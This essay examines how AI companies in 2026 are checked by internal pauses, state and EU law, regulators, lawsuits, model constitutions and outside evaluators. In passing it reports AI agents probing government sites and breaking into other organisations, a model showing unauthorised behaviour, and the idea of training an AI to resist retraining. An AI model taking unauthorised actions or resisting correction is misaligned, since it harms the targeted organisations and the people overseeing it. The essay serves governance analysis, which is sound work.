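A company's own rules can take effect overnight, which laws rarely can. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The public learned of the pause near the end of its first week. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI worked on the safeguards and decided when it was confident enough, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

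OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its researchers had raised concerns, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once OpenAI weighed this against unauthorised behaviour. The company had overridden its testers' unease about GPT-4o in April 2025, but this time the internal check worked, despite the commercial cost.

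It was also an unusually easy week to say no. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on government websites, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. The test would be stronger if a rival had just released something better and nobody in Washington was paying attention.

On the day of that delay, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptably low. Nuclear operators also write safety cases, but a regulator can reject theirs, whereas OpenAI both writes and accepts its own. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each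 new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

A written case would be useful even if a friendly colleague approved it, because it would record what staff believed before a test began, such as that the agents could not reach the internet. An investigator could later compare those beliefs with what happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators had to reconstruct much of this.

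Companies can change their own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a good reason to rewrite it, but a company that wanted to loosen its rules could give the same reason, and an outsider would have to compare the two versions line by line to tell the difference.

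### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

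The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic will start pretraining in January with better methods than it had in November.

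A shorter restriction might have more effect. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research that improves later ones. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delay grows because each generation of models helps to make the next. Amodei proposes a legally required initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In the same forecasting model, this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

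All these figures are medians of wide distributions, for a process nobody has yet observed. They also measure only one benefit of the delay. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a security flaw that someone would have used to steal the model, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

The delay is more informative as a test of who is in charge. Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and new shareholders had no way to prevent it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless its AI helped to build better AI. The delay is modest evidence against the first conclusion, but the second suggests that Anthropic has a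 reason to keep any delay short.

The delay binds only Anthropic, and its leaders can end it when they choose. Amodei makes a much larger promise in the same essay, that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely. But Anthropic would make that judgment itself.

### Laws on models that stay inside the company

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Better methods could let a company train a dangerous model below the computing threshold.

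The law requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, which must address catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

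The companies still write their own frameworks and can amend them, but they must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken the rules quietly. State law exempts the summaries about internal use from public disclosure, so the public would have to rely on officials to notice if a company sent in a poor one.

SB 53 also defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and that involves certain kinds of conduct, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping to make a biological weapon. A director's use of a perfectly contained AI to win elections or outwit regulators would probably fall outside this definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet this law and European rules, is similarly narrow. It applies to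 internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when something circumvents oversight mechanisms, and a chief executive who does the overseeing would not need to circumvent them to misuse a model.

Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks over a model's whole life, including the risk of losing control of it. However, the Act's duties mainly concern models that companies place on the European market, so they are weakest for models that a company never sells, which are the ones most likely to be controlled by a few people.

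SB 53 and the European code both try to protect employees who report dangers. SB 53 forbids large developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their managers, and requires an anonymous channel for reports inside the company. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. In the imaginary laboratory, that might include the researchers but would probably exclude the technician, who could be the only person to see what the director was doing at night. Under the European code, the signs of a healthy company include telling staff about its whistleblower policy every year and letting them report risks to the authorities without retaliation.

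Other laws protect people who report crimes, but they are little help to an employee who discovers that the director has been asking a superhuman adviser how to dominate an industry, because that may be legal.

Experts had low expectations of legal measures before most of these existed. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists to judge 11 kinds of measure over three rounds in early 2025. With each round, the specialists became more doubtful that most of the measures could work. They ranked mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising, and incentives to find and disclose risks among the most promising. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

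The survey is old for this subject. Since then, AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems, and both OpenAI and Amodei have called for mandatory national rules. But the specialists' scepticism about Washington still looks reasonable. When asked about AI in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

### Investigators and a lawsuit

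Federal and state officials have also used older laws. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

A company can't set the scope of a subpoena the way OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. But the commission mainly examines whether a business has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, and someone who uses an unreleased model against a rival or an elected official may not have deceived any consumers.

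California sued OpenAI on 16 November over that break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case could show what particular managers knew, which OpenAI's own reports don't establish, because lawyers can demand internal messages and question witnesses under oath. But the parties could settle first and keep much of this private.

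Lawsuits mostly come after the harm. That is tolerable when the harm is a hacked company, but much less so if the defendant has used a superintelligence to escape the courts' reach. Lawsuits help against that danger mainly by deterring it, since an executive who expects to testify one day may hesitate.

### An AI that refuses its maker

The checks so far all depend on a person finding out in time. Anthropic has tried to build one into the AI itself. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models, which describes how they should think and behave and is used to train them. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people have always needed to seize power illegitimately. Just as a soldier can refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

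To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair or relies on fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the person to account, and whether the plan relies on secrecy. Claude must never help with the most extreme attempts. If Claude becomes persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good for everybody, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

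Forethought had recommended rules of this kind nine months earlier. If such a rule worked, even the AI copies working for the chief executive could refuse to help a plotter who had replaced people with AI.

Anthropic writes the constitution, trains the models on it and can change either. Under the constitution, Claude should give very high priority to safety, meaning that it should not undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may object openly to an instruction or decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist retraining. A leader who wanted an accomplice could therefore have Claude retrained first and ask for help afterwards, so Claude's refusal to help protects the public only while somebody else controls the retraining.

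Anthropic could make the refusal harder to remove by training Claude to resist such changes. That would be a stronger check on the company, but it would be disastrous if Claude's values turned out to be wrong, which is why Anthropic says it puts oversight first. Nobody has found a way to let a company correct its AI's mistakes without also letting it train away the AI's scruples.

Publishing the constitution helps a little, because outsiders can see when it changes and test whether public models follow it. They can't easily test a model that stays inside the company, and the constitution doesn't fully cover models that Anthropic trains for specialised uses. Training also doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, as Claude models showed when they broke into three organisations during hacking tests.

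Forethought recommends security that would hold against senior executives, so that no executive acting alone could access an unrestricted model or plant a secret loyalty in one. It accepts that a powerful leader might remove many protections on the way to seizing power. But the leader would have to remove them one at a time, with reasons that colleagues would accept, and some people might never consider a coup unless they had an easy opportunity.

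### Nadella's division of labour

Microsoft's chief executive would rely less on the model's character. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) suggests that organisations treat AI models like employees who could do damage, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The company that makes a model would supply its abilities, and the organisation that uses it would decide what it may see and do, through controls outside the model.

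In practice, no model would check its own work, and no important outcome would depend on a single model. Each significant action would leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. An authorised person could stop a model mid-task. Most of this is ordinary good practice in computer security, and some of it would have helped OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

Microsoft would also profit from the proposal, because it sells the cloud services and security software that businesses would use to run such controls. If customers switch freely among models, bargaining power shifts from the firms that make the models to the firm that runs the surrounding system. Microsoft's position is complicated, since it also owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 reorganisation. Its interest may explain why Nadella writes much more about distrusting the model than about distrusting the organisation that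 runs it, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

That organisation holds all the authority under his plan. The controls would protect a bank from a faulty model or a dishonest supplier, but not the bank's customers from the bank. They also need adapting for an AI company that uses its own model, because the supplier and the user are then the same people. A tamper-proof record of the director's questions would be a serious obstacle to misuse only if someone other than the director, from outside the organisation, could read it.

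### Who checks the checkers?

Each of these measures gives power to more people, and the doubts about gatekeepers apply to those people too. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Assessors might go easy on OpenAI in the hope of a job there, or leak what they learn, so the programme has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. OpenAI also supports a California bill on standards for AI auditors, but whoever enforced those standards would need oversight as well.

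Overseers can check each other in a circle, so they don't need to form a chain in which each is more trustworthy than the one below, with a perfect person at the top. A state can sue a company, a court can rule against the state, legislators can change the law the court applies, and voters can replace the legislators after reading what the company's employees told a reporter. None of them needs to be especially good, as long as each has some reason to expose the next one's failings and enough information to do it.

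Adding overseers is fairly safe when their interests differ. An outside evaluator builds its reputation partly by finding faults, which hurt the company's reputation, so the two are unlikely to want the same cover-up. Public records make this safer still, because nobody has to trust a particular reader. Suppose a thousand outsiders independently read a published safety report, and each has a 0.5% chance of spotting a serious flaw. The chance that at least one of them spots it is about 99.3%, which is better than a single inspector who catches 90% of flaws. Independent researchers found the OpenAI agents' messages on a German programming site in a similar way. However, outside readers can't help if the company left the flaw out of the report.

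Extra overseers help much less when the people they check also choose them, pay them or decide what they may look at. The shared directors at OpenAI have this weakness, and evaluators who work inside a company by invitation have it to some degree. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which would at least prevent a company from dismissing all of them when their findings became inconvenient.

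Some new overseers create risks of their own. An evaluator who only reads records can do limited harm, but one who can run a model without its safeguards could also misuse it. Amodei proposes that the government should be able to block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models, through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland agrees despite "many huge problems", because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. But an official who can block a model can also offer to approve it in return for something, such as unrestricted use by the army. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how hard a government may push for such use. If a president appoints the regulators, commands the army and buys the AI, several checks that look separate depend on the same person.

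These checks also depend on people inside the companies. Boards, evaluators, reporters and courts learn most of what they know about a company from its employees, and in November 2023 employees with no formal authority overruled OpenAI's board by threatening to leave. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI would have fewer people who could see what its leaders were doing, and hardly anyone whose threat to leave would matter.
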